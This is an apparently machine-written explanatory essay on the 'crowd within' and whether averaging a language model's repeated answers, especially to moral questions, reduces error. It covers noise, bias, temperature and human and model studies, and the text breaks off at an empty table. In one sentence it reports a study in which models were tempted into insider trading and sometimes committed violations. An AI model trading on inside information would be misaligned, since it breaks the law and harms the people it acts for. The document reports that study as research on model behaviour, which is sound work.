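# The Crowd Within and the Averaging of a Language Model's Repeated Moral Answers

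## Repeated answers, noise and bias, and the argument from analogy

Psychologists have found that when one person guesses the same quantity twice, the average of the two guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess alone. They call this the crowd within, or the inner crowd. The name plays on an older finding about outer crowds, in which the estimates come from different people. The standard example of an outer crowd is a competition that the scientist Francis Galton watched at an English livestock show in 1906. According to *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), some 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The mean of their guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

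A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, also gives varying answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and researchers have begun to treat those answers as a crowd. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) starts from Galton's ox and examines whether averaging many estimates from a single model (GPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5) reduces error. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) also cites the experiments on the human inner crowd, but does not assume that a model works by the same mechanism. Both papers study numerical estimates. Averaging a model's answers to moral questions relies on the same reasoning, and it is far from obvious that the reasoning holds when nobody can measure the right answer.

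One invented example will serve throughout. Somebody asks a model ten times, starting afresh each time, whether a nurse may tell a dying patient a comforting lie. Seven answers end in yes and three in no. Each answer is a run, and its final yes or no is its verdict. The procedure is ordinary. For *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), researchers drew ten long answers to each of a set of everyday moral dilemmas and compared the values that the answers favoured.

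### Why the runs differ

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model scores every possible next token based on the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to draw one token at random, and adds it to the text. One run on the nurse's question might open with the patient's peace of mind and another with the patient's right to know. Because each token affects the ones after it, the two runs can reach opposite verdicts.

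A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability, so a low temperature makes the likeliest tokens even likelier and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Suppose a model replies with a single word and at temperature 1 gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. The probability of "yes" rises to 84% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 60% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, so every run should produce "yes". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has defined temperature in its documentation as the "amount of randomness injected into the response", with a default of 1.0.

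The same documentation warns that even temperature 0 does not make results fully repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because servers handle requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order produces slightly different rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can change which one is chosen. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. *M-GATE*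 (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, adds that in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, an early divergence has more text in which to compound.

How much the runs vary depends on the model as much as on the temperature setting. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), researchers gave models a word and asked for an association 100 times. At temperature 2, the paper's measure of variability was 33.8 for a Mistral model and 27.5 for a Llama model, not far below the 38.4 for human respondents, but only 2.6 for a Qwen model. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains the difference. Temperature can only flatten a distribution the model already has, so if nearly all the probability is on one response, repeated sampling will keep returning it. Temperature also affects moral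 answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), several OpenAI models' answers to a moral questionnaire rapidly became less consistent as the temperature rose.

Nothing carries over from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as "stateless", meaning that the model receives only what the user sends with each request. If a researcher sends the same question again in a new request, the model has no access to its first answer. (An optional feature stores a conversation for a short time, and a researcher who wants fresh runs leaves it off.) A person who guesses twice, by contrast, usually remembers the first guess. The independence holds only for separate requests. If a researcher asks for five estimates within one response, as in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias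 Language Model Judgments*, the later estimates depend on the earlier ones.

Users of some of the newest models cannot control the spread of the answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and the related sampling settings out of their requests. Anyone who wants a steadier answer from such a model needs another method, and the obvious one is to ask repeatedly and average the answers.

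### Target, centre, noise and bias

Four terms are enough to describe what averaging does to a set of runs. The target is what an answer is supposed to match, such as the weight of the ox for Galton's visitors. The centre is the average of the answers one judge would give if asked the same question endlessly. Noise is the scatter of the judge's answers around the centre, and bias is the distance from the centre to the target.

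*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. A noisy team's shots scatter widely but evenly around it. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, a viewer can still see which teams scatter their shots, but cannot tell an accurate team from one with a bent gunsight. So we can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but we need the right answer to measure bias. Anyone looking at a model's moral verdicts can likewise see how much they vary but not whether they are biased, and perhaps nobody knows the right answers.

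In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the book focuses mostly on disagreement between people who ought to be interchangeable, such as two judges sentencing for the same crime. Repeated runs involve another kind of noise, the scatter within a single judge, which Kahneman set aside as "very confusing". Noise is a statistical matter, according to the interview, and it makes no sense to blame it for the error in any one judgment. This applies to both kinds. Likewise, it would be wrong to call only the three runs in which the model answered no to the nurse noisy, because all ten runs are draws from one distribution.

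If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the ten verdicts on the nurse have a mean of 0.7. The model's centre is its long-run share of yeses, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. A model with no leaning either way, whose centre is 0.5, would still give seven or more yeses in about one in six sets of ten runs.

The centre also depends on the temperature. In the one-word case above, it moved from 0.7 to 0.84 when the temperature halved, though the model was unchanged. Real shifts can be larger. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested models in a scenario that tempts them into insider trading, with 300 runs per model at each temperature. Changing the temperature moved one model's violation rate by up to 48 percentage points, while repeated batches at a fixed temperature differed by only 3 to 10.

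### What averaging removes

The standard measure of inaccuracy is the squared error, the square of the distance between an answer and the target. *The wisdom of crowds in one mind* (Rauhut and Lorenz, 2011) derives how it behaves under averaging. The error of any one answer is its distance from the centre plus the centre's distance from the target. Squaring that sum and averaging over all the answers the judge might give yields the squared bias plus the variance of the noise. The cross term disappears because the positive and negative distances from the centre average to zero. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

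Now let the judge give t independent answers and take their mean. The mean has the same centre as a single answer, so the bias does not change. Its scatter is smaller, because answers that are too high partly cancel answers that are too low, and for independent answers the variance shrinks in proportion to their number. Hence:

expected squared error of the mean of t answers = bias² + (noise variance ÷ t)

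Suppose the truth is 100 and two judges each give answers that scatter with a standard deviation of 10, so the noise variance is 100 for each judge. The first judge's answers centre on 80, a bias of 20, and the second's centre on 98, a bias of 2.

| Answers averaged | Expected squared error, centre 80 | Expected squared error, centre 98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 4 + 100 = 104 |
| 4 | 400 + 25 = 425 | 4 + 25 = 29 |
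| 10 | 400 + 10 = 410 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| 100 | 400 + 1 = 401 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| without limit | 400 | 4 |

Averaging four answers removes 15% of the first judge's error and 72% of the second's. The two judges are equally noisy, so averaging removes the same amount of noise from each, but noise made up nearly all of the second judge's error. No number of repetitions brings the first judge's error below 400.

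Language models can closely resemble the first judge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that a Gemini model at temperature 1 answered 1875, plus or minus 5, to a factual question whose correct answer was 1992. If the 5 is a standard deviation, the squared bias is 13,689 and the noise variance is 25, so averaging infinitely many runs would remove only about 0.2% of the squared error. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the scatter but moved the answer to 1870, slightly further from the truth. Lowering the temperature is therefore no substitute for averaging, because it can shift the centre of the answers, while averaging reduces the scatter without moving the centre.

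For the nurse, the formula gives quite different errors depending on whether the right answer is yes or no, which the seven yeses and three noes do not reveal. Assume that the model's centre really is 0.7, so the noise variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the right answer is yes, the target is 1, the bias is 0.3, and averaging ten runs cuts the expected squared error from 0.30 to about 0.11. If the right answer is no, the target is 0, the bias is 0.7, and averaging cuts the error from 0.70 to about 0.51.

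Van Dolder and van den Assem further divide bias into a part shared by everyone in a population and a part specific to the individual. Averaging one person's answers reduces neither part, while averaging across different people reduces the individual part and the noise but not the shared part. The equivalent for language models is to average across different models, which would also leave any bias the models share.

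### The argument

With these terms the defence of averaging a model's moral answers can be set out as an argument from analogy, with four premises:

1. Averaging one person's repeated estimates reduces error.
2. It does so because the estimates scatter around a centre that lies near the target.
3. A model's repeated moral answers scatter in the same way.
4. There is a target for the centre of those answers to be near.

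Therefore, the averaged verdict is better than a single one.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The fact that averaging helps people gives a reason to expect it to help a model only if whatever makes it work in people is also present in the model. Premise 3 asserts that it is, but the words "in the same way" are easy to read as claiming too little. Ten runs that split seven to three do scatter, but the argument needs them to scatter around a centre near the right answer. Whether they do depends on bias, which the scatter doesn't measure.

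A defender might reply that premise 2 is stronger than it needs to be. By the formula, the mean of several answers has a lower expected squared error than one answer whenever there is any noise, however large the bias. This is correct, but it supports only a weak version of the conclusion. The first judge's expected squared error in the table fell only from 500 to 425, which still leaves a typical error of about 20, and the Gemini model would have gained almost nothing. The guarantee also covers only answers on a numerical scale. A nurse at a bedside needs a yes or a no rather than 0.7, and when the runs are combined into a single choice, for instance by majority vote, repetition can make a wrong verdict more likely.

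The reply does not address premise 4 either. Studies of both kinds of crowd have relied on a known correct answer. For Galton's outer crowd it was the weight of the ox, and for the inner crowds that van Dolder and van den Assem studied it was the exact number of objects in a container at a Dutch casino. Without a correct answer, there is no bias or squared error for the formula to calculate. Averaging would still reduce the noise, but that would make the answers steadier, not more accurate.

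The next section, on the crowd within in people, covers the evidence on premises 1 and 2. Two later sections cover the evidence on premise 3, one on whether a model's repeated answers behave like a person's and one on how a model's moral answers vary. Premise 4 is philosophical and has its own section, on what a moral verdict could be accurate about.

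## The crowd within in people

The modern evidence for premise 1 begins with an experiment by the psychologists Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the crowd within*. They asked 428 people over the internet eight factual questions whose answers were percentages, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess at all eight, which nobody had been told to expect. They asked 255 people for it immediately and the other 173 three weeks later.

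In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was, overall, more accurate than either guess alone. The confidence interval for the reduction in error was about 2.5% to 10% for people who answered again immediately and about 12% to 20% for people who waited. Vul and Pashler found that averaging with an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess, and averaging with a delayed one helped about a third as much. Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in both groups, so the gain cannot have come from people looking up the answers in between.

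### A guess as a sample

Vul and Pashler concluded from this result that a guess is a sample from an internal probability distribution. On their account, a person thinking about the airports has a range of possible figures in mind, some likelier than others, and reports one of them. A second guess is another draw from the same range, so averaging the two partly cancels their errors. The improvement from averaging is evidence against the alternative that the first guess already uses everything the person knows and the second is just the first plus random noise. If that were true, the average would contain half the noise, and its expected squared error would exceed that of the first guess by a quarter of the noise's variance.

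When two guesses differ, the squared error of their average is always lower than the average of their squared errors, however the guesses were produced. The difference is a quarter of the squared gap between the guesses. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, the squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The average guess, 115, has a squared error of 225, which is lower by 25, a quarter of the squared gap. The argument depends on whether the average also beats the first guess, which is the one a person would otherwise have given, and only an experiment can show that.

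### Replication and the effect of waiting

*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated both the immediate and the three-week versions of the experiment, after four earlier attempts to repeat the immediate version had given mixed results. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data and asked psychology students in Leuven the same eight questions, in Dutch and with updated answers. The final samples were 471 students who guessed again at once and 140 who guessed again after three weeks. The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, for these students and for the original participants.

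| Study and timing of the second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either guess every time, so the crowd within replicated in a careful study. The benefit of waiting did not clearly replicate. Among the Leuven students, averaging lowered the error of the first guess by 48 points when the second guess came immediately and by 50 when it came three weeks later, which is no real difference. Measured against the second guess, the gain grew with the delay, from 73 points to 121, but Steegen and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and they found no significant increase when they ran it on the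 original data.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how close people's centres lie to the truth, the subject of premise 2. If the two guesses of Vul and Pashler's delayed group were independent draws from one distribution, averaging them would remove half the noise variance. The squared error fell from about 576 for a single guess (the mean of 542 and 610) to 447 for the average, which implies a noise variance of about 258 and a squared bias of about 318. The typical centre would then lie about 18 percentage points from the truth. This estimate is crude because the two guesses were not equally accurate, as draws from one distribution should be. Still, it suggests that more than half of the squared error would remain however many guesses each person averaged.

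The largest body of data on delay between estimates comes from the casino contests that van Dolder and van den Assem studied. A Dutch state-owned chain, Holland Casino, ran the contests at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015 and offered €100,000 for the closest estimate of the number of objects in a container. The players submitted nearly 1.2 million estimates, and about 60,000 people each year submitted more than one. Averaging two estimates that a player entered at the same moment improved accuracy by 16–18%. When more than five weeks separated the estimates, the gain was about 30%. Over the same range of delays, the correlation between the two estimates fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5. The players chose their own timing, so people who returned weeks later may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the gain.

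These figures appear to favour waiting much more than the Leuven result does, but much of the difference comes from how the gain was measured. Van Dolder and van den Assem compared the error of the average with the mean error of the two estimates, and the average always does better on that measure. On the same measure, the Leuven students gained about 10% when they guessed again immediately and 15% after three weeks, while Vul and Pashler's participants gained about 15% and 22%. In all three studies, delayed guesses differed more from the first ones, relative to their error, than immediate guesses did. It is less certain that waiting makes the average a better replacement for the first guess, because the Leuven students' delayed guesses were further from their first ones but also clearly less accurate.

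### One person against two

Van Dolder and van den Assem also used the casino data to compare inner and outer crowds. They calculated how many different people's estimates one would have to average to match the accuracy of averaging several estimates from one person. Five estimates from one person matched single estimates from about 1.5 people, and ten matched those from between 1.6 and 2. They then fitted a curve to the falling error and extended it to infinitely many estimates from one person, which would match single estimates from between 1.6 and 2.1 people.

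Even that figure overstates the benefit of repeated guessing, because the players may have learned something between guesses. They were free to talk to each other, work out a better method or average their own earlier attempts. Their later estimates were more accurate than their earlier ones, unlike the second guesses in the table. If a player's fifth estimate is better than the first, some of the improvement from averaging all five comes from the better later guesses rather than from noise cancelling out.

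To separate noise from learning, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each person's estimates in random order instead of the order of submission. A late, well-informed estimate was then as likely to come first as last, so any improvement from adding estimates had to come from averaging itself. They treated the outer crowd the same way, using all of the early estimates instead of only each person's first. With learning removed from the comparison, averaging endless estimates from one person was only about as accurate as averaging estimates from one and a half people (1.46 to 1.57).

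This number reveals how much of a person's error is stable. As the previous section explained, the authors divide bias into a part that everybody shares and a part specific to the individual. Call the variance of the individual part P and the variance of momentary noise N. The two kinds of crowd then have these expected squared errors:

endless guesses from one person = shared bias² + P

one guess from each of T people = shared bias² + (P + N) ÷ T

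The two are equal when T = 1 + N ÷ P. If T is about 1.5, N is about half of P, so the stable differences between players had about twice the variance of the noise within each player.

Longer gaps between estimates help a little. The influence of one guess on the next is estimated to halve about every eight days. Even if people waited until it had vanished, the limit would rise only to between 1.75 and 2 people.

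Such comparisons make it easy to miss how much error remains after averaging. The researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale because a few players guessed enormous numbers. Converted back, the 2013 figures mean that a typical first estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly six, and the average of a player's first two estimates by a factor of nearly five. The average was better but still far from the 12,564 objects in the container. Premise 2 is therefore only half right about these players, because their estimates did scatter, but often around centres far from the target.

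An older experiment shows that an inner crowd can equal an outer one under special conditions. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes how, in the 1930s, the psychologist J. R. Stroop had people rank the same set of weights by heaviness, with some returning up to 50 times. Combining rankings from one person brought them as close to the true order as combining rankings from different people. The weights looked identical, so nobody could remember an earlier ranking and repeat it. In other tasks too, people with a smaller working memory, who can keep less in mind at once, gain more from averaging their own guesses. But forgetting removes only the influence of one guess on the next, so for the inner crowd to match the outer one, Stroop's participants must also have had few stable errors of their own in judging heaviness.

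### People who gain little or nothing

The gain from averaging one person's answers can be close to zero. In *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) asked 64 people for probabilities instead of quantities. Participants read statements such as "Atlanta has a larger population than Buffalo" and gave the percentage chance that each was true. Each pair of cities appeared four times in about an hour. The experimenters scored each answer by the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Single answers had an average score of 0.252, where lower is better. Averaging a person's two answers to the same statement gave 0.250, and averaging answers from two people gave 0.234.

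Somebody who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Averaging their own repeated answers brought these people to about that score, while including one other person's opinion made their score noticeably better. The percentages in the averaged answers also matched the proportion of true statements slightly less well than those in the single answers.

Ariely and colleagues offered two explanations and could not decide between them. The first is that a person's answers were too similar. They had a correlation of 0.66, and at that level two answers may be too few to show a gain that more answers would reveal. The second is that the source of the correlation matters. Answers from different people correlated almost as strongly, at 0.57, yet averaging those did help. On this view, one person's answers all draw on the same information, so averaging can remove only the random error added to it,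 whereas another person may know something different about Buffalo. Ariely and colleagues expected that averaging within a person would still help where people answer less consistently.

The experiment is relevant here because the probability that a statement is true is closer to the yes or no that ends a run about the nurse than a weight or a date is. But it is a single experiment with one kind of question, and the participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

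Practice can also remove the gain. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each of the six possible numbers appeared ten times, in a new arrangement each time. Among 63 untrained people, averaging one person's answers improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it more. Another 62 people first did 12 practice trials in which they learned the right answer after each guess. Their squared errors were about a fifth as large from the start, but averaging each person's own answers no longer helped. They gave nearly the same answer each time, and that answer was still typically about 14% off. Averaging across the trained people still improved accuracy.

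Twelve practice trials at counting asterisks made people more reliable and more accurate, but almost all of their remaining error was bias. That much training does not make anyone an expert in the ordinary sense, and the task is very different from medicine or law.

The benefit of averaging also depends on the type of question. The review by Herzog and Hertwig found benefits for percentages, historical dates and correlations, but mixed results for quantities with no obvious limits on a reasonable answer. One experiment they cite found gains for dates and percentages but none for questions such as the distance from Barcelona to Hamburg. Giving people upper and lower limits for such questions did not produce a gain.

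### Making the second guess differ

If a second guess helps too little because it resembles the first, an obvious remedy is to make people think differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out how much the second guess can differ and still improve the average. If the truth is 100 and the first guess is 110, the average is closer to the truth than the first guess whenever the second guess lies between 70 and 110. A second guess of 75 is more than twice as wrong as the first, yet the average of 92.5 is an improvement. The second guess can miss by almost three times as much as the first if it falls on the other side of the truth, but if it falls on the same side, it must be closer than the first.

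Their method, dialectical bootstrapping, is meant to move the second guess into this range. Participants assume that their first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, and consider what those reasons imply, including whether the estimate was too high or too low. They then make a new estimate from this new perspective. Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who dated 40 historical events such as the discovery of electricity. About half used the method, and the rest simply guessed again.

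Averaging a student's two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for students told to argue with themselves and by 0.3 points for those who simply guessed again. Averaging with a random other student's guess would have improved it by 7.1 points. The two guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases with the instructions and in 7.9% without them. About a quarter of the students who argued with themselves ended up less accurate.

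The contrast between 4.1 and 0.3 probably exaggerates the advantage. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median improvement across the 40 events. A student who repeats the old answer on more than half of the events gets a median of zero, however much the other guesses improve. Students who are only asked to guess again have more reason to repeat themselves than students who have just listed their own mistakes. Critics found that the difference between the groups disappeared when they used measures of accuracy that did not depend on the share of repeated answers.

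In a related technique, participants make their second guess as a friend with whom they often disagree would make it. The research included five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people and more than 53,000 estimates, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd* (2020). The researchers also describe it in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*. Averaging helped more when people took the disagreeing friend's view than when they just guessed again. Taking the view of a friend with whom they usually agree was no better than a plain second guess, so the benefit came from the disagreement and not from imagining another person. The researchers think the exercise makes people rely less on their first guess. In support, they found that people would consider more extreme figures for the disagreeing friend than for themselves.

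The technique backfired on questions whose answers lay near the end of a scale. In one study, people estimated what percentage of American adults own a cell phone. The correct answer was 95%, and those who took the disagreeing view had less accurate averages than the others.

### Prompts that make the average worse

Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found a prompt with roughly the opposite pattern of success. In nine studies with 8,465 people, they showed participants their first guesses and asked for different second ones. Before guessing again, some participants had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low. Most of the questions were about other participants' preferences and habits, such as the percentage who preferred cats to dogs. The question about direction seems harmless, and dialectical bootstrapping includes a version of it.

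In the first five studies, asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low lowered the share of cases in which the average beat the first guess, although the drop was not always statistically significant. In the one laboratory study, the share fell from 55% to 49%. Asking whether 50% was too high or too low had no such effect, so the harm came from considering the direction of one's own error.

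Gaertig and Simmons explain why with an imaginary participant called Sally, whose guesses scatter around the true answer of 55% with a standard deviation of 10. If Sally first guesses 62% and then draws again from the same distribution, the second guess will probably be lower, and the average of the two guesses has a 64% chance of beating the first. If Sally instead tries to decide whether 62% was too high, cannot tell, and picks a direction at random, the second guess scatters around 62%. The direction is then right only half the time, and the chance of improvement falls to 44%. This is the random nudge that Vul and Pashler thought they had ruled out. Their simulations also showed that fresh draws usually help even when the draws centre on a value two standard deviations from the truth.

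After the prompt, participants more often moved further from the middle of the scale, even though most first guesses were already too far from it. In a sixth study, Gaertig and Simmons therefore included questions with extreme answers, such as the percentage of people who own a television (95%) or have swum with sharks (6%). First guesses on such questions tend to be too moderate. With the prompt, the share of cases in which the average was more accurate rose from 53% to 58% on these questions, but fell from 51% to 48% on questions with moderate answers.

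The two prompts suit different questions. Suppose somebody guesses that 25% of people prefer cats to dogs, when the answer is 36%. Averaging that guess with a disagreeing friend's 45% would give 35%, whereas somebody who decided the guess was too high might lower it to 22%. If the same person guesses that 90% own a television, averaging with the friend's 60% would make the estimate much worse, while averaging with a more extreme second guess of 94% would improve it. Choosing the right prompt requires knowing roughly where the truth lies relative to the first guess, and somebody who knew that could simply correct the guess.

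These experiments are also evidence that the sampling account is incomplete. If both guesses were draws from one distribution, they should be equally accurate, and averaging should always help. But even among participants who did not get the extra question, first guesses were significantly more accurate than second guesses in five of the nine studies and significantly less accurate in one. In two studies, the average beat the first guess no more than half the time. Gaertig and Simmons suspect that people sometimes draw a new guess and sometimes deliberately adjust the first. However, they counted how often the average beat the first guess, whereas Vul and Pashler measured the size of the errors. An average that wins only half the time can still have a lower mean squared error if it wins by more than it loses.

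### What people do with two guesses

People shown two guesses seldom average them exactly. In the study with the Barcelona and Hamburg question, students saw their own two estimates and were paid for the accuracy of a third. Only about a tenth consistently averaged the two. More than a quarter gave a third estimate outside the range of their first two on most of the questions. As a group, the students' third estimates were no more accurate than their first, although averaging the first two would have improved accuracy on the dates and percentages.

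Other experiments are more encouraging. According to Herzog and Hertwig's review, people usually settle on a figure between their two estimates, and they choose averaging most often when an experimenter offers it as an explicit option. They are also somewhat able to tell which of their estimates is better, but in the studies so far, not well enough to beat averaging consistently. The gain in these experiments is therefore mostly one that somebody else can get by averaging a judge's answers, since judges left to themselves often miss it.

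Every question in these studies had a checkable answer or an accepted stand-in for one. For example, Gaertig and Simmons scored guesses about upcoming basketball games against the betting market's predicted margin. Even the questions about tastes, such as cats or dogs, asked how many people had a given preference, not which preference was right. Herzog and Hertwig's review lists as an open question whether the inner crowd works at all for judgments that are not quantities.

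## Whether a model's repeated answers behave like a person's

According to premise 3, a model's repeated moral answers scatter in the same way as a person's repeated estimates. Nobody can check a moral answer against a known truth, so it makes sense to start with factual questions. If a model's repeated answers to those do not behave like a person's guesses, there is little reason to expect its moral answers to do so.

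### A fresh run and a second guess

A fresh run is better than a human second guess in one respect, because the model has no access to its earlier answers and so cannot stay close to the first one or merely adjust it, as people sometimes do. Its runs are therefore closer than people's guesses to the independent draws in Vul and Pashler's account. Van Dolder and van den Assem could only estimate what their players would gain if the influence of earlier guesses wore off completely, whereas separate runs have no such influence.

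For the same reason, waiting before asking a model again brings no benefit. If delay helps people, it is because they forget their first guess or think of something new. A model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute each token's score, are the same three weeks later. If the developer replaces the model in the meantime, the second answer comes from a different model and belongs to an outer crowd.

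A model's runs also have more in common than two guesses by one person. They share the same weights and prompt, and differ almost entirely because tokens are sampled at random. A person's knowledge is also mostly the same on both occasions, but their mood, attention and recent experience may differ. A model can still approach a problem differently on different runs, but only experiments can show whether that variety is enough to cancel its errors.

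### Two meanings of "correlated errors"

Researchers who find that averaging fails for language models often blame correlated errors. The phrase has two meanings, and in one of them the errors of separate runs are not correlated at all. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) has the clearest measurements of both. The study used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fifteen open models, whose weights anyone can download, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems. The models had between 3 and 72 billion weights and included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

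The true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, so Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten. If the true answer is 100, answers of 10 and 1,000 are both off by one power of ten. The problems were hard for these models. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers came within half a power of ten of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by more than a factor of 100.

A model's repeated answers to a single problem scatter around a centre, and when one run landed above that centre, another was no more likely to do so. After the researchers allowed for differences in prompt wording between batches, the correlation between two runs' distances from the centre was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every model. Real groups of thirty runs were also almost exactly as accurate as thirty answers picked at random from all the model's answers to that problem. In this sense the runs are independent,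 as the formula for averaging requires, so their deviations from the centre tend to cancel.

Across all 529 problems, the errors of two runs of the same model had a median correlation of 0.906. If one run overestimates the coffee by a factor of 1,000, a second run probably overestimates it by a similar factor, because the model's centre for that problem is too high. On another problem, both runs may be far too low. The runs did not influence each other. Their errors were correlated because both contained the model's bias on each problem, which may be called its question-level error.

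The two findings are compatible. The runs are already separate and the question-level error remains, so a researcher can't repair averaging by keeping the runs from influencing each other.

### How much thirty runs are worth

The size of the question-level error determines how many independent answers a set of runs is worth. Let A be the variance of a model's question-level errors across a set of questions, and B the average variance of the noise around its centre on each question. The share of the total that comes from the question level is ρ = A ÷ (A + B). Averaging N runs leaves A as it is and divides B by N, so the variance of the error becomes:

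A + B/N = (A + B) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

N answers with wholly unrelated errors would bring the variance down to (A + B) ÷ N. Comparing the two gives the effective number of answers:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less about a country from thirty interviews in one village than from thirty spread across it. If ρ is 0, thirty runs count as thirty. If ρ is 0.906, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.906, or 27.3, and thirty runs count as only 1.10 independent runs. Extra runs hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is also 1.10 after rounding. In the rough calculation from Vul and Pashler's delayed group, bias made up a little more than half of people's squared error, which would give a limit of about 1.8 guesses. The questions and scales were too different for an exact comparison, but repeated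 runs of these models seem to add much less information than a person's repeated guesses do.

Groups of thirty runs reduced the average distance from the truth by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that thirty runs would have reduced it by between 74% and 79% if errors of the same size had fallen at random on either side of the truth. The median reduction was therefore about a fortieth of what unbiased runs would have achieved.

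The 1.7% is smaller than one might expect from the effective number. Averaging thirty runs at ρ = 0.906 removes about 9% of the squared error. But Fortuna and Bertalanič scored plain distance from the truth, capped at five powers of ten, and noise adds little to the average distance when the answers are already far off. Suppose a model's centre is three powers of ten too high and its runs land half a power above or below it equally often. The runs miss by 3.5 or 2.5, which averages 3, the same distance as the centre, so averaging them makes the answer steadier but on average no closer to the truth.

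The researchers repeated the analysis on 500 Fermi problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and on 15 questions about how many objects fit into a container.

| Questions | Question-level share ρ | Thirty runs count as | Median cut in error | Largest cut for any model | Cut if runs were unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 Fermi problems | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.7% | 5.4% | 74–79% |
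| 500 Science Olympiad problems | 0.887 | 1.12 | 1.0% | 5.7% | 57–76% |
| 15 container questions | 0.763 | 1.30 | 2.1% | 21.7% | 81–85% |

All fifteen models' estimates were skewed toward about a million, so the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This pattern explains only 17% of the question-level error in the median model. Mistakes in the answer key also explain little of it, since removing the 29 suspicious problems changed the models' typical error on a problem by about 5%. The rest comes from particular problems on which a model is consistently wrong.

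The experiment probably understates how much a more capable model's answers would vary between runs. The researchers prompted the models to give a number before their reasoning, and switched off the long chains of thought where runs can diverge. They also used a low temperature of 0.4 for most of the data. They did not test closed models or reasoning models working in their usual way. An answer about the nurse could easily vary more if it came after several paragraphs of argument.

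### Voting on yes-or-no questions

The nurse's question calls for a yes or a no. An experiment in *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that because it used questions with two possible answers. Five open models (Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of gpt-oss and two sizes of Qwen3) each answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0.

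The researchers then combined the answers using five rules: the majority answer, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence in each answer, a vote weighted by how popular the model expected its answer to be, and the answer that proved more popular than the model had predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer. The table compares the average accuracy of single answers with that of the majority answer at a temperature of 1.0. BoolQ contains factual questions, and Com2Sense asks whether everyday scenarios make sense. The other columns cover expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and predictions of events that happened after the models were trained.

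| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
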